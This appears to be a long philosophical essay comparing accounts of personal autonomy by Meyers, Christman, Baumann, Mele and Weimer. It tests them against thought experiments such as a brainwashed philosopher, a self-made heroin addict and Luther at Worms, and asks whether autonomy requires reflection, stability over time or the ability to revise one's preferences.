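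The most plausible reading of Meyers is therefore that a person must have used her skills on the plan at some point, though not necessarily when she adopted it. This brings Meyers close to Valdman on the large decisions that shape a life. For smaller traits and habits, Meyers is closer to a forward-looking test, because she requires only that the person be ready to notice when something is wrong and look for the cause. In a person's history, Meyers cares mainly about how the person has used her skills, and only secondarily about what caused the preference.

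Even so, the theory may not support the common judgment that Beth's zeal for philosophy is not her own. If the brainwashers left her skills intact, her considered approval of that zeal seems to meet Meyers's requirements, unless they also implanted the standards she judges it by. But maintaining a plan takes time, which matters to Holger Baumann, who draws on Meyers in his own account of autonomy. Approval on a single morning would not show that Beth would notice if philosophy began to bore her.

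### Skills that society teaches

Meyers accepts that society shapes people's skills as well as their preferences. She thinks that nearly everyone is born with the potential for these skills, but that people learn to question themselves only through dealing with others, and that some institutions encourage this while others systematically undermine it. Using the skills to examine one's preferences may therefore only continue society's influence. This objection does little to weaken her view, because she never claimed that autonomy comes from a part of the self that society has not touched. Skills learned from others can also be used to question them, as when a child who learns arithmetic from her teacher uses it to find mistakes in the teacher's sums.

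The comparison with arithmetic works only if the training is reasonably good, and Meyers argues that it often isn't. Using studies available in the 1980s, she argued that the usual upbringing of girls left women less confident and more easily influenced than men, and encouraged them to identify with fewer possible lives. These effects weaken what her later list calls volitional and self-nurturing skills. Boys learned to avoid talking about their feelings, which weakens introspection and communication. She judged that women's autonomy was damaged more overall. The studies are too old to establish how men and women differ now, but they illustrate how an upbringing can strengthen some skills and stunt others.

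A more troubling possibility is an upbringing that leaves someone's skills strong in general but weak on one subject. For example, a man might examine his career and friendships with great insight but feel such dread at any doubt about his religion that he drops the doubt at once. An observer who knows only that he is thoughtful would then have poor evidence that his faith is his own. Meyers can handle this case by asking whether he has used his skills on his faith in particular.

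### Oppression that survives reflection

Critics mainly object that a person may use these skills well and still keep what oppression has taught her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who excels at her work, has many friends, and leads an active life. But she feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, cosmetics and body. She has absorbed the idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance, and she may use that same idea to judge her wish to look different. Benson aimed the example at Christman's historical test, but it is also a problem for Meyers, since the student might use all seven skills and still approve of her wish.

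Meyers answers that women who have well-developed skills, practice them often, and use them for important decisions are, in the long run, less likely to submit to oppressive practices and more likely to join others in opposing them. She does not think any capacity for autonomy gives complete protection. Her answer is a prediction about people in general, so we cannot use it to decide whether this student's wish is her own. If the wish survives skilled scrutiny, Meyers has to accept that it may be hers.

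Some feminist philosophers avoid this result by declaring that certain preferences cannot be autonomous. Susan Babbitt, for instance, holds that a woman cannot autonomously defer to her husband, and suggests that a conversion experience she did not choose may free her from the preference to do so. Meyers objects that an involuntary conversion can also produce a mindless follower of a cult. Without a way to tell which converters to trust, Babbitt's theory leaves people's autonomy to luck. Meyers also cites Serene Khader's point that two women may behave identically for different reasons, so we cannot identify the effects of oppression from behavior alone and have to inquire together with the women concerned.

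### Women who accept genital cutting

In a 2000 article, Meyers applied her view to a much harder case, female genital cutting. This practice involves cutting or removing part of a girl's or woman's genitals, usually for cultural reasons, and can cause severe and lasting injury. Meyers observes that some women who take part conclude that tradition, social cohesion, or marrying and having children matter more than bodily integrity. She argues that we could conclude that such women never comply autonomously only if people agreed about values far more than they do. She also does not assume that women who resist the practice are always more autonomous than women who accept it.

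This claim is about whose decision it is. It does not make the practice acceptable or imply that every woman who accepts cutting does so autonomously. In the same article, Meyers warns that value-neutral theories, which place no limits on what people can autonomously choose, should allow for the possibility that a smoothly functioning self is "in need of rigorous scrutiny and drastic overhaul". The warning applies to her own theory, because a woman whose whole outlook supports cutting may feel no conflict prompting her to examine it. Integration, which is the aim of the skills, could then remove one of the main prompts for using them.

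She proposes strengthening the skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her account of several education programs. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to empathize with women who had developed infections, and with the families of women and girls who had died. A third invited them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. A person without inner conflict lacks new material for introspection and imagination, and these exercises provide it.

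The programs also influence the women, and their designers decide which feelings and comparisons to bring up. Meyers can reply that the programs leave the women better able to judge both the practice and the programs themselves. This is a good reason to prefer them to forced conversion. But it makes the verdict on any particular woman provisional, since another exercise might always have led her to see something she had missed.

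### Whether the skills contain values

Benson argues that Meyers's theory is less neutral than she supposes. Meyers holds that people need self-respect to develop autonomy competency, and self-respect is a moral attitude. Benson calls the theory "weakly substantive" because it builds a moral value into the requirements for autonomous choice without forbidding any particular choice.

In her 2014 chapter, Meyers replies by distinguishing the choices a theory of autonomy allows from the values it relies on to describe the process of choosing. She says her theory does not limit what people can autonomously choose, but admits that it relies on many values, including rationality, creativity, self-esteem, resilience, tenacity and corrigibility, or openness to correction. She compares it to the experimental method in science, which depends on values such as accurate data and replicable results but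 does not dictate what experiments will find. People also need not believe in her theory's values to be autonomous. A child with a fortunate upbringing may acquire the skills without thinking about them, just as she learns to walk without understanding her muscles.

This is a good answer to the objection that the theory dictates people's choices, but it does not show that every way of life is equally likely to pass. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who wears what her husband prefers and willingly moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and ranks those she has below his. Meyers's theory allows a woman to choose deference, but self-nurturing skills include the ability to appreciate the worth of one's own pursuits, and a woman who used them fully would be unlikely to defer so completely. Meyers might welcome this result, since she expects the skills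 to wear away preferences that oppression has produced. Someone who sincerely prizes humility above self-esteem could fairly object that the procedure favors Meyers's ideal over hers.

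## Christman and Baumann: reflection sustained over time

John Christman wants a test of authenticity that someone who prizes humility above self-esteem could pass as easily as anyone else. He is mainly interested in autonomy as a political status that entitles people to speak for themselves when a society decides its rules. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) explains his concern that if the definition of autonomy ruled out certain desires or ways of life, autonomy would become one ideal among many, and people who rejected that ideal would lose their political status for doing so. Christman therefore makes authenticity depend on how a person would react to her own preferences if she reflected on them properly, whatever those preferences are.

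### Judging the preference instead of the process

In 1991, Christman judged a preference by the process behind it, so the violinist's resentment of her training counted against her love of playing. In his 2005 chapter *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he accepts that this formulation was too limited. He instead judges a preference by how the person would feel about it once she knew its history. Someone can think her upbringing was too strict and still be content with how she turned out, so the violinist's love of playing can be her own.

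A preference's history still matters because learning it can change how a person feels about the preference. Christman imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. She has suppressed the memory. If she would disavow the cause after learning why she is devoted to it, her autonomy is in doubt.

The fullest version of the test is in Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions, which concern a person's basic values and commitments. Slightly simplified, a person is autonomous relative to a commitment if:

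1. she is competent to form effective intentions to act on it;
2. she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
3. supposing that she reflected on it critically and at length, in a variety of conditions and with an adequate account of how she came to have it,
4. she would not be alienated from it, which would mean feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life; and
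5. nothing that distorts reflection would constrain her while she reflected.

Competence is a modest requirement. Baumann summarizes a 2007 version of the test, in which a person is competent if her beliefs and motives contain no obvious contradictions, she does not seriously deceive herself, and she can carry out her intentions when nothing outside her gets in the way.

For Christman, a person who is alienated from a trait dislikes it, acts on it half-heartedly, experiences it almost as an external force, and wants to change it or at least resist its effects. Because a lack of enthusiasm doesn't count as alienation, the test is easier to pass than Frankfurt's ideal of identifying with a desire without reservation. Christman thinks everyone has some inner conflict and that it may be healthy to accept it with irony, so a man who is ruefully fond of gossip can be autonomous in gossiping. But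 acknowledging that a trait is part of oneself isn't enough to pass the test, since an addict may admit that his craving belongs to him and still want to be rid of it.

The reflection must have the same result in a variety of conditions, so that a passing mood does not settle the matter. The ambition of Stanley, Meyers's changeable social worker, would fail this test if he would accept it on zealous days and reject it on timid ones. The reflection must also be free of distorting influences. Christman's examples include drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that keeps someone from considering other ideas, and an education that gives a person little chance to raise questions. One sign that a person is free of such influences is that she can realistically imagine choosing differently if she came to value the alternative.

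### Hanna and Peter

Baumann applies Christman's test to two imaginary people, Hanna and Peter, who are both strongly competitive and want to win whenever someone challenges them or does better than they do. They may have had the same education and live in the same surroundings. When they reflect on this disposition and how they came to have it, Peter feels alienated from it and Hanna does not. The test therefore implies that Hanna's competitiveness is her own and Peter's is not.

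The verdict on Hanna depends on why she is content. Perhaps her upbringing left her unable to reflect on her competitiveness, and she would feel alienated from that inability if she understood its cause. Her contentment would then count for nothing. It would also count for nothing if it constantly came and went as her situation changed.

A person's history matters in this test only through their reaction to it. Two people with the same history can get different results, and even a terrible history does not disqualify a preference that the person would accept knowing all the facts. Neither would be possible if the test depended on origins alone. Weimer calls Christman's theory "historically sensitive" but does not count it as a historical theory, because it makes autonomy depend on how the person would respond in an imagined situation.

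### Commitments that a person could not give up

Christman rejects judging preferences by their origins alone, but he does not require revisability either. Liberals often answer communitarian critics by saying that people can form and leave social ties as they choose. According to a review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman finds this answer untenable. People do not join a gender or a race as they join a club, and even when they could leave a group, they often regard membership as a fixed part of who they are. Some commitments define a person so completely that requiring her to be able to reject them would be "an unrealistic demand for autonomy as a social value". Martin Luther, who is said to have declared that he could do no other, could therefore hold his faith autonomously if sustained reflection would not alienate him from it.

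Christman's test and a forward-looking test can give different results for the baker who inherited her parents' business. Suppose she could never bring herself to close the bakery, even if she came to believe that she should, but would still be content to run it after thinking at length about her damaged lungs and how her parents had frightened her out of other ambitions. Her preference passes Christman's test because she would not want to repudiate it, but it fails a forward-looking test because she could not change it if she found the reasons against it convincing.

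In a note, however, Christman does require that an autonomous person be able to shed the traits from which she feels deeply alienated, though she need not be able to shed all her values and convictions. If the baker came to hate the bakery and still could not leave it, her staying would no longer be autonomous. Alice, the addiction specialist who cannot get rid of the craving she gave herself, is in the same position.

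This concession raises the question of whether alienation matters in itself or only when the person is stuck. Quante objects that a person does not lose her autonomy with respect to a trait just by judging it unfavorably, because judging oneself critically is an exercise of autonomy. He thinks the idea that alienation undermines autonomy is tempting because we imagine someone who cannot get rid of the trait, or whose self-rejection leaves her unable to act. If Peter dislikes his competitiveness and is steadily training himself out of it, he seems to be governing himself well.

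Quante's objection makes revisability matter again, but only for preferences a person would reject. If she would accept a preference on full reflection, it can be hers even if she can't change it. A preference she would reject threatens her autonomy mainly when she can't change it. This seems more plausible than requiring every preference to be revisable, since few people would say that a mother's love for her children is less her own because she could not stop loving them.

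Christman also argues that a capacity for reflection is too weak a requirement. Someone might be able to reflect on her traits but never do so, and go on acting from motives she would find unacceptable if she did. An unwilling addict may reflect on his life with great insight and still be unable to resist his cravings. The addict is not a counterexample to a revisability requirement, because he cannot change what he rejects. The unreflective person is a harder case for that requirement. Martin, the surgeon who followed his parents' plan, might be able to examine his career and leave it, but never examine it. He might also be appalled by it if he did. If so, his preference is already his own on a purely forward-looking test, but not on Christman's, because he would find it unacceptable on reflection.

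### Peter changes his mind

In Baumann's objection to Christman, Peter takes a job in a place where people greatly value competitiveness. His feelings of alienation suddenly fade. He can't fully explain why, but he now enjoys competing and is pleased to notice how often he wants to. Nothing distorts his reflection. Before the move, he would have repudiated his competitiveness in a wide variety of circumstances, but now he would accept it just as reliably.

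Christman's conditions imply that Peter was not autonomous relative to his competitiveness before the change and is autonomous now. Baumann finds this inadequate because it leaves out how Peter changed his mind. His discomfort may have faded by luck, or he may have adapted to his new colleagues. In either case, Baumann would not call the change autonomous, even if Peter knows how his surroundings influenced him and does not object. But if his colleagues showed him that rivalry can be friendly, and he reconsidered whether his old dislike of it had been fair, he may have learned something about himself. Christman's conditions imply the same result in all these cases because Peter ends up equally content in each.

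One might reply that Peter's new attitude is not robust, since his earlier attitude would return if he went back to his old job. But the fact that the change is reversible does not show whether Peter can revise the attitude himself, because a second move could change him as passively as the first. Christman also cannot require people to have the same attitudes in every environment they might live in. Almost nobody would meet that requirement, and people who were right to learn from a new environment would fail it along with those who had merely adapted. If Christman requires an attitude to be stable only within a person's present way of life, Peter meets the requirement.

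Another reply is that the 2009 version of the test requires Peter to fit his competitiveness into an acceptable story of his life, including his past. This would help if his conversion left a gap that he could not explain to himself, but people easily find stories that flatter them. Peter could say that he had been too timid to enjoy his talents until he found colleagues who appreciated them, and he might believe this whether or not it was true.

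### Being open to change and able to resist it

Baumann proposes two conditions that an account of autonomy over time should meet. It should allow for autonomous change, so that people are not "caught up in themselves". It should also allow people to resist and emancipate themselves from their surroundings, so that they are not "caught up in society". Peter needs to be able to listen to his new colleagues and look at himself from their point of view, but also to disregard their approval if he finds that his old misgivings were right.

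Neither ability is much use without the other. A man who never let anyone challenge his view of himself would be hard to manipulate, but he could not learn from a friend who saw him more clearly. Someone who took on the values of every group he joined would change easily but never decide which values to keep. Baumann calls the abilities an autonomous person needs "self-exploration" and "emancipation", and says his description of such a person closely resembles Meyers's.

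The condition of emancipation comes partly from Baumann's discussion of Marina Oshana, who thinks autonomy consists partly in having a secure social position and adequate options. On her view, Hanna is not autonomous if everyone around her insists on competition and she has no realistic way to leave, however content she is. Baumann replies with the example of a person who loses her job and the resources that made her independent. If she responds creatively and gradually makes herself depend less on other people's goodwill, she seems to show a good deal of autonomy, and it would be odd to say she has none until her finances recover. Baumann adds that nobody can stay in such circumstances forever without losing autonomy, since people need relationships to keep the ability to respond in this way.

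The same need makes it difficult to judge Peter's change from his thoughts alone. Baumann cites Joel Anderson's argument that theories of this kind cannot distinguish a change of mind from self-betrayal. Anderson thinks the distinction requires the idea that people account for their actions to others. An old friend might remind Peter that he used to think his competitiveness made him unkind. If Peter can explain why he now believes he was mistaken, this is some evidence that he changed his mind for a reason. If he can only say that everyone at work is like that, he may have adapted without noticing.

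### Whether autonomy exists at a single moment

Baumann concludes more broadly that autonomy is diachronic, meaning that it holds over a stretch of time and cannot be determined at a single moment. Christman's 2007 account starts with a person's autonomy relative to a particular trait at a particular time, and defines her autonomy over a longer period as being autonomous relative to enough traits for long enough. Baumann thinks this gets the order wrong. In his view, autonomy belongs to a person's way of living and consists in abilities that extend over time. He compares it to trust and friendship, which nobody could find in two people by examining their minds and circumstances at one instant.

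Christman would agree that observers may need time to find out whether someone's attitude is stable. Baumann makes the stronger claim that even someone who knew everything about a single moment could not tell whether a person was autonomous at that moment. He admits that he cannot fully establish this, and his examples support it better for some parts of autonomy than for others. Changing one's mind well takes time, like learning a language. But a swimmer still has the ability to swim while asleep. Similarly, Peter might be able to resist his colleagues on his first morning at work, although nobody could be sure until they had put pressure on him.

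A forward-looking test that depends only on whether Peter can revise his competitiveness can in principle be applied to him as he is today. If the test also requires him to stay alert to reasons against being competitive and respond to them as they arise, it has to be applied over a longer period. Baumann's argument gives us a good reason to prefer the longer period when judging how someone leads her life. It is less useful to a doctor who has to decide this afternoon whether to respect a patient's refusal of treatment.

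Baumann acknowledges this limit. He is describing an ideal for people who want to lead lives of their own and does not intend it to settle when others may interfere with someone's decision or hold her responsible. He therefore says he is not primarily criticizing Christman, whose political purposes may require a different concept. He also reports that Christman told him he would treat autonomy as essentially diachronic in his 2009 book. But Baumann suspects that they still disagree. Christman came to this view because he thinks selves extend over time, while Baumann thinks the abilities do too.

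### Reflection that never takes place

Christman requires only that reflection would not alienate a person from her commitments, so she never has to actually reflect. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is too weak. A woman could never wonder whether her life was a good one and still be fully autonomous, because she would have approved of it if she had. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

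Some of Christman's own examples suggest a reply. He imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been thinking about the value of her relationship and her commitment to it. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, her partner may be shocked and their bond may suffer. Reflection can also weaken a commitment within one person by raising doubts. Requiring love or faith to survive an actual examination before it counts as a person's own could therefore damage the commitment being tested, a risk that an imagined examination avoids.

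However, the same examples make it harder to trust the result of an imagined examination. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. Jude breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of her leaving, yet when he reflects, his Christian upbringing leads him to describe his feelings as a friend's concern for a relative. Reflection alienates him from a love that Christman considers more truly his own than his scruples. Longer reflection in other circumstances might correct the mistake, but applying the test to Jude would then require knowing how he would think after overcoming much of his upbringing, and it is unclear who could know that.

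The reviewer has a related worry about who judges authenticity. Christman wants citizens to speak for themselves in politics. But if authenticity depends on what someone would conclude on reflection, other people can in principle work that out for her, and might overrule what she actually says. They would also have little reason to defer to her account of her own life if she had never thought about it.

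Christman's 2005 chapter partly answers this worry by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A person has epistemic authority about her values if she knows them better than anyone else. Christman doubts that people generally have it, citing psychological research on how often they misidentify their own motives. A person has normative authority if others ought to let her speak for her values even when she might be wrong about them. He argues that citizens need only normative authority, because political principles are valid for people only if they endorse those principles themselves. He adds that defending a position in public commits a person to it, and that the discussion may lead her to reconsider.

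This explains why a neighbor who claims to know a woman's true values better than she does is not entitled to vote on her behalf. It does not show that her unexamined values are her own, and much of what people care about never comes up in public debate. Martin may go forty years without anyone asking him to justify being a surgeon. If he would accept his career on reflection, Christman's test implies that it has been his own all along. That seems right for small preferences and ordinary affections, but less convincing for a plan that has shaped his whole life, especially since he has ignored repeated signs that it doesn't suit him.

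To decide when actual reflection is needed, Quante suggests presuming that adults are autonomous and examining a case only when someone has a specific reason for doubt. Nobody needs to inspect a man's fondness for his sister, but Martin's guilt and his misery during his training are reasons to ask whether he has ever considered another life. This is a sensible way to treat other people, but it does not settle what makes a preference authentic once there is doubt.

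### Whose standards guide the reflection

Quante also asks whose standards the imagined reflection should follow. If it follows the person's own, any influence that distorted them may also distort the result. If it follows standards that most people would find reasonable, the result may no longer reflect who she is. Christman's theory is meant to preserve the person's own point of view, so he has to rely mainly on her standards.

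Weimer objects that Christman's test will have difficulty with the psychological twins, Ann and Beth, because each woman's reaction depends on her present mental structure, and theirs are alike. The test can still separate them in some versions of the case, since they would be reflecting on different histories. Ann would learn that her love of philosophy grew in the ordinary way, and Beth would learn that her dean had hired brainwashers. If Beth would be horrified and want her old values back, her zeal for philosophy fails the test.

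But suppose the brainwashers anticipated this and made Beth so devoted to philosophy that she would forgive any means of bringing her to it. When she learned the truth, she might be angry with the dean for deceiving her but still be glad of the result, like the violinist who resents her teachers but loves to play. Her zeal would then pass the test. Christman himself made almost the same objection to Robert Young's test in 1991.

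Christman's later test has a defense that Young's lacked, because it excludes reflection under distorting influences. He describes these as factors that guarantee a particular result. Beth's implanted devotion may do that, but so may a mother's love for her children, which no amount of reflection would lead her to repudiate. If Christman excludes Beth's devotion and not the mother's love because brainwashers produced the devotion, he is judging it directly by its origin. If he excludes only influences that now prevent someone from concentrating, raising questions or imagining alternatives, Beth's devotion need not count as a distortion, because the brainwashers could have left these abilities intact.

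Baumann's account has a clearer implication for Beth's transformation, which is that she did not change autonomously. She neither explored the new values before she acquired them nor had a chance to resist them. This too is a judgment about how the change came about, although it concerns her part in it more than the psychologists' methods. It applies only to that change, so Beth could still come to lead a philosopher's life of her own over the following years. She would have to listen when old friends asked what had happened to her other interests, and be able to resist the dean's encouragement when she thought her friends had a point.

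## What the ability to revise consists of

Baumann wants Beth to be able to listen to her old friends and to resist the dean, but this doesn't specify what that ability consists of. Weimer gives a more precise answer by considering people who have lost control of a preference that was once clearly their own. Because these preferences began well, the problem must be in how the person keeps them now.

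The political philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a person's preference is autonomous. On the "global" method, a preference she formed autonomously stays autonomous for as long as it lasts. On the "aggregative" method, she must also be maintaining it autonomously now. The case of Alice, the addiction specialist, is a strong reason to prefer the aggregative method.

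### Alice cannot carry out her judgment

Alice made herself a heroin addict as an experiment. She now rationally judges that it is too dangerous and that she should get rid of her craving at once, but she cannot. Mele, who devised the case, thinks that if Alice governed herself in this matter, she would do what she judges best. Instead, he writes, she is "stuck with the standing desire and victimized by it".

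In 1993, Mele proposed a condition that accounts for this verdict. A person who has a desire throughout some period has it autonomously during that period only if either:

1. she is capable of shedding the desire during the period; or
2. she is incapable of shedding it during the period, but does not rationally judge that it would be best to do so.

Alice meets neither requirement. A person fails this condition only by being stuck with a desire that they rationally want to be rid of. A smoker who thinks he should lose his taste for cigarettes, and could, but keeps putting it off, does not fail it. He is weak-willed, but whether he goes on wanting cigarettes is still up to him.

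Mele's better-known compulsion condition, from 1995, does not cover Alice, because she used her own capacities to produce the craving and nothing bypassed them. Yet Mele retells her story in the same book and holds that, although she developed the craving autonomously, she at one time possessed it nonautonomously. Weimer concludes that Mele needs to add a condition on how people keep their preferences, and that his theory allows him to do so.

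Whether Alice can shed her craving depends partly on how much time she has. She cannot do it this week, but she might after a year in a clinic. Because Mele's condition applies to a particular period, she can lack autonomy now and regain it later. The condition does not specify which period a friend should consider when deciding whether her craving deserves any deference.

### The second addict cannot consider the question

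Weimer imagines another woman who takes up heroin as an experiment. She has exceptional willpower and access to rehabilitation programs, so she could get rid of her craving if she judged that she should. But she never considers whether to stop. When she is not absorbed in the pleasure of the drug, she is thinking about how to get more. If she did try to reflect, her attention would soon return to heroin, or she would irrationally conclude that the experiment was safe and under her control.

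The second addict passes Mele's 1993 condition because she is capable of shedding her desire. She would pass even without her willpower, since she never judges that she should shed it. Weimer thinks it is a mistake to count her as passing and that she is just as stuck as Alice. The experiment has turned out to be dangerous for both women. Alice concludes that she should shed her desire but can't, while the second addict has the willpower to shed hers but is unable to conclude that she should.

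The problem also arises without drugs. A man who drops every doubt about his religion as soon as he has it might still be able to leave his church if he decided to. He would then satisfy Mele's condition, as would someone who had considered the doubts and answered them.

The example also shows that an ability to revise may depend on other people. Weimer counts the rehabilitation programs among the things that would enable the second addict to quit. If the programs closed, she might lose this ability without any change in her mind. A test that includes such help depends on more than a person's present mental structure, even if most of the ability lies in her mind.

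### Deciding when a preference needs review

Arneson's account of autonomy supplies what Mele's condition leaves out. He thinks an autonomous person chooses a plan of life through critical reflection and then stays disposed to review it if "disturbing or unanticipated evidence" indicates that she should. She need not keep looking for such evidence, and if her life goes smoothly, she may never have to reconsider her plan.

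Arneson lets the person decide how much evidence against her plan would trigger a review, but she must stay disposed to reconsider that decision if something surprising casts doubt on it. Weimer illustrates this with a version of Alice who distrusts her own judgment while using heroin and decides to reconsider the experiment only if her husband asks her to. She would have to reconsider relying on him if she learned that he had become an addict himself or that he planned to divorce her and use her addiction to win custody of their children.

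But suppose that her husband is trustworthy but says nothing, and that Alice learns how dangerous the experiment is. Weimer argues that Arneson faces a dilemma. If the danger gives her no reason to reconsider her arrangement with her husband, her craving is still autonomous, which is hard to believe. If it does give her a reason, this can only be because a competent husband would have asked her to stop. In that case the danger was already a good reason to reconsider the craving, and the arrangement makes no difference. Weimer therefore drops the person's own threshold and asks directly whether the evidence warrants a review.

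This is persuasive about heroin, but less so about commitments whose value depends partly on not reopening them too easily. A nun may expect periods of doubt and resolve not to treat them as reasons to leave her order. A married couple may resolve not to reconsider their marriage after every bad month. Arneson's version gives such people more say over what should make them think again, but if they choose the threshold badly, they can leave a bad preference unexamined. Weimer thinks there is a fact about when evidence calls for review, but he does not try to specify the standards that determine it. Without those standards, someone who regards convents as a waste of life could see reasons for review everywhere and conclude that the nun was failing to respond to them.

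### Noticing, judging and carrying out

Weimer makes two more changes to Arneson's condition. He applies it to single preferences instead of to a whole plan of life, and he requires that the person be able to conduct the review rationally. He then combines it with a version of Mele's condition. A person has a preference autonomously only if:

1. she is disposed and able to review the preference rationally if disturbing or unanticipated evidence that calls for a review becomes available; and
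2. she is capable of shedding the preference if the review leads her to judge rationally that this would be best.

Weimer offers this as a necessary condition, to go with some requirement about how the preference developed. It involves three abilities, which the baker's lung trouble can illustrate:

- **Noticing that a reason for review has arisen.** The baker lacks this if she coughs every morning but never wonders whether the flour is to blame. She might judge the matter sensibly if someone else raised it.
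- **Judging the reason soundly.** She lacks this if she listens to the doctor and always concludes that flour cannot hurt her, because her father baked until he was eighty.
- **Carrying the judgment out.** She lacks this if she decides that the bakery is no longer worth the risk, tries to interest herself in other work, and finds that she wants to run the bakery as much as ever.

Alice lacks only the ability to carry out her judgment. The second addict has that ability but lacks the other two. She doesn't notice that she has a reason to reconsider, and she couldn't think soundly about it if she did.

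Weimer's condition also requires a disposition to review one's preferences. Martin, the surgeon who followed his parents' plan, therefore fails it even if he can examine his career and leave it. His misery during his training was evidence that he should reconsider, and he was not disposed to respond to it. Weimer does not require people to examine everything, though Valdman seems to. A man who has never deliberated about whether to love his sister can love her autonomously if nothing has given him a reason to deliberate and he would respond properly if something did. Weimer says people may go for long stretches on "auto pilot" about a preference, passively watching for evidence that bears on it.

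Weimer considers a weaker requirement, that a person need only have responded properly to the evidence she has actually encountered. Someone who never encountered evidence against a preference would meet this requirement even if she could not have reviewed that preference. Weimer rejects this version because he thinks autonomy requires being ready to respond to such evidence, even if none ever appears. He also thinks it doesn't matter how someone lost the ability to review her preferences. A person who loses it in a car accident is no more able to maintain her preferences autonomously than someone who destroys it on purpose.

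A woman with advanced dementia may still love her garden, as she has for fifty years, but be unable to review this love rationally. Weimer's condition implies that her love is no longer autonomous. That may be right if the question is whether she governs herself. It is harder to accept that the love is no longer her own, and her family would have good reason to keep taking her to the garden. The condition may therefore be a better test of whether someone now controls a preference than of whether it belongs to her.

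### Evidence that never arrives

The ability to notice reasons is of little use to someone whom others misinform. Mele imagines a king, George, who wants above all to do what is best for his kingdom. George learns about the kingdom only from his advisers, who systematically lie to him so that his decisions will make them rich. Mele thinks George does not rule autonomously, because without accurate information he cannot control whether he achieves his aims.

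Weimer disagrees. He compares George to a fourteenth-century alchemist who wants to turn lead into gold. Given the science of the time, no plan the alchemist could make would have more than a negligible chance of success. But he gathers what information he can, thinks about it carefully, and carries out his experiments. Weimer thinks the alchemist directs his own life in this respect even though he is bound to fail. In his view, autonomous action requires only enough information to form a plan that the person could rationally consider promising.

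Mele and Weimer disagree about how people act on their preferences, but their disagreement also matters for how people keep them. Weimer's condition for keeping a preference requires people to respond to evidence only when it "becomes available". Suppose that George becomes devoted to a policy that is starving the north of his country, and his advisers hide the famine from him. He has every ability the condition requires and has not ignored anything, so his devotion meets the condition. The alchemist's meets it for the same reason. Many people would still think that something is wrong in George's case that is not wrong in the alchemist's. But the cases differ in what George's advisers did to him, not in his ability to revise.

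### Luther and the devoted father

The best-known objection to requiring revisability comes from commitments that people cannot give up. In 1521, the Diet of Worms, an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, demanded that Martin Luther retract his writings. He is supposed to have answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Frankfurt uses Luther to show that being unable to abandon a commitment need not make a person passive or unfree. Mele gives the similar example of a father so devoted to his children that he cannot now give up his concern for them or even weaken it.

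Weimer considers the requirement that a preference is a person's own only if she can shed it. He gets this requirement by taking the part of Mele's compulsion condition that concerns practical unsheddability and applying it to every preference, however it began. Under it, neither man's commitment is his own. Weimer rejects the requirement as far too strong, as Christman does. It would count a person's shallowest preferences as most securely hers, since those are usually the easiest to drop.

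Mele's 1993 condition avoids this result because neither Luther nor the father judges that he should give up his commitment. But the second addict could pass for the same reason, so the condition cannot fully explain why the two men seem autonomous. A better explanation has to distinguish their steadiness from her inability to think.

Weimer's combined condition does this by making the requirement conditional. Luther must be able to recognize a good reason to abandon his convictions if one appears, and then to abandon them because of it. This is different from being able to abandon them at will. A man at an upstairs window may be unable to make himself jump when he has no reason to, but able to jump if the house is on fire. Similarly, Luther may be unable to give up his convictions on the day of his appearance because he finds the case for them conclusive, but still be able to give them up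 if that case collapsed.

Weimer alters the example to show that the conditional requirement rules out some cases. On the evening before his appearance, Luther receives reliable evidence that the biblical passages behind his reforms are not authentic, because a rebellious translator inserted them a generation earlier. If Luther's commitment made him unable to understand this evidence or consider it sincerely, he would resemble the second addict. If he saw what it implied but still could not change his convictions, he would resemble Alice. In either case, we would begin to doubt that he was governing himself.

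The historical Luther may have had the flexibility Weimer requires. According to the report Weimer cites, Luther told the assembly that he would retract if Scripture or clear reason convinced him he was wrong. This nearly matches the conditional requirement, although saying that one is open to persuasion does not prove it. Nobody presented Luther with a forged Bible, so anyone judging him would have to rely on how he handled less drastic objections.

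### The threat to the children

Weimer also uses an altered version of the father's case, taken from Mele. CIA agents convince the father that they will make sure his children flourish if he uproots his parental values, and will destroy the children's lives if he does not. His devotion now gives him a decisive reason to get rid of it. Weimer thinks that if the father cannot see this, his values control him. If he sees it but cannot stop caring, he is in Alice's position.

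This case is less convincing than Luther's. The forgery would show Luther that he had been wrong about what the Bible teaches, but the threat only gives the father's love bad consequences. His children are as lovable as before, so the threat does not show that he has been wrong to love them. Someone who cannot believe that the earth is flat when a kidnapper demands it is not defective as a thinker. Similarly, a father who would give anything to protect his children but cannot stop loving them on demand does not seem to have lost control of his love as Alice has lost control of her craving. He has no objection to the love itself, whereas the danger of heroin is a reason against taking it as well as against wanting it.

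The requirement is more plausible if it concerns only reasons that bear on whether something is worth wanting. Suppose the father's constant attention is making his children anxious and dependent, and his friends tell him so. If he cannot recognize this, or recognizes it but cannot change how he cares for them, he lacks some control over his devotion. But he could respond to this reason and still love them. This suggests that revising a deep commitment often means changing its form, and that being able to do this matters more than being able to give the commitment up entirely.

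### Reasons a person has already answered

Whether evidence gives a person reason to review a preference depends on what they have already considered. Tasting a new flavor of ice cream may be a reason to reconsider one's favorite, but someone who has tried it before can order the usual without reconsidering. Weimer applies the same idea to Luther, who after years of theological study can dismiss a familiar argument for indulgences, the Church's remissions of punishment for sin, because he took it into account when he formed his views. A less learned reformer with the same views may need to think about the argument because it is new to him. If he dismisses it as Luther does, he may be unable to consider it.

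Two people can respond to an argument in exactly the same way even though only one of them is failing to respond to a reason. Weimer's condition is about what a person can do from now on, but an observer applying it needs to know something about the two people's pasts to tell them apart.

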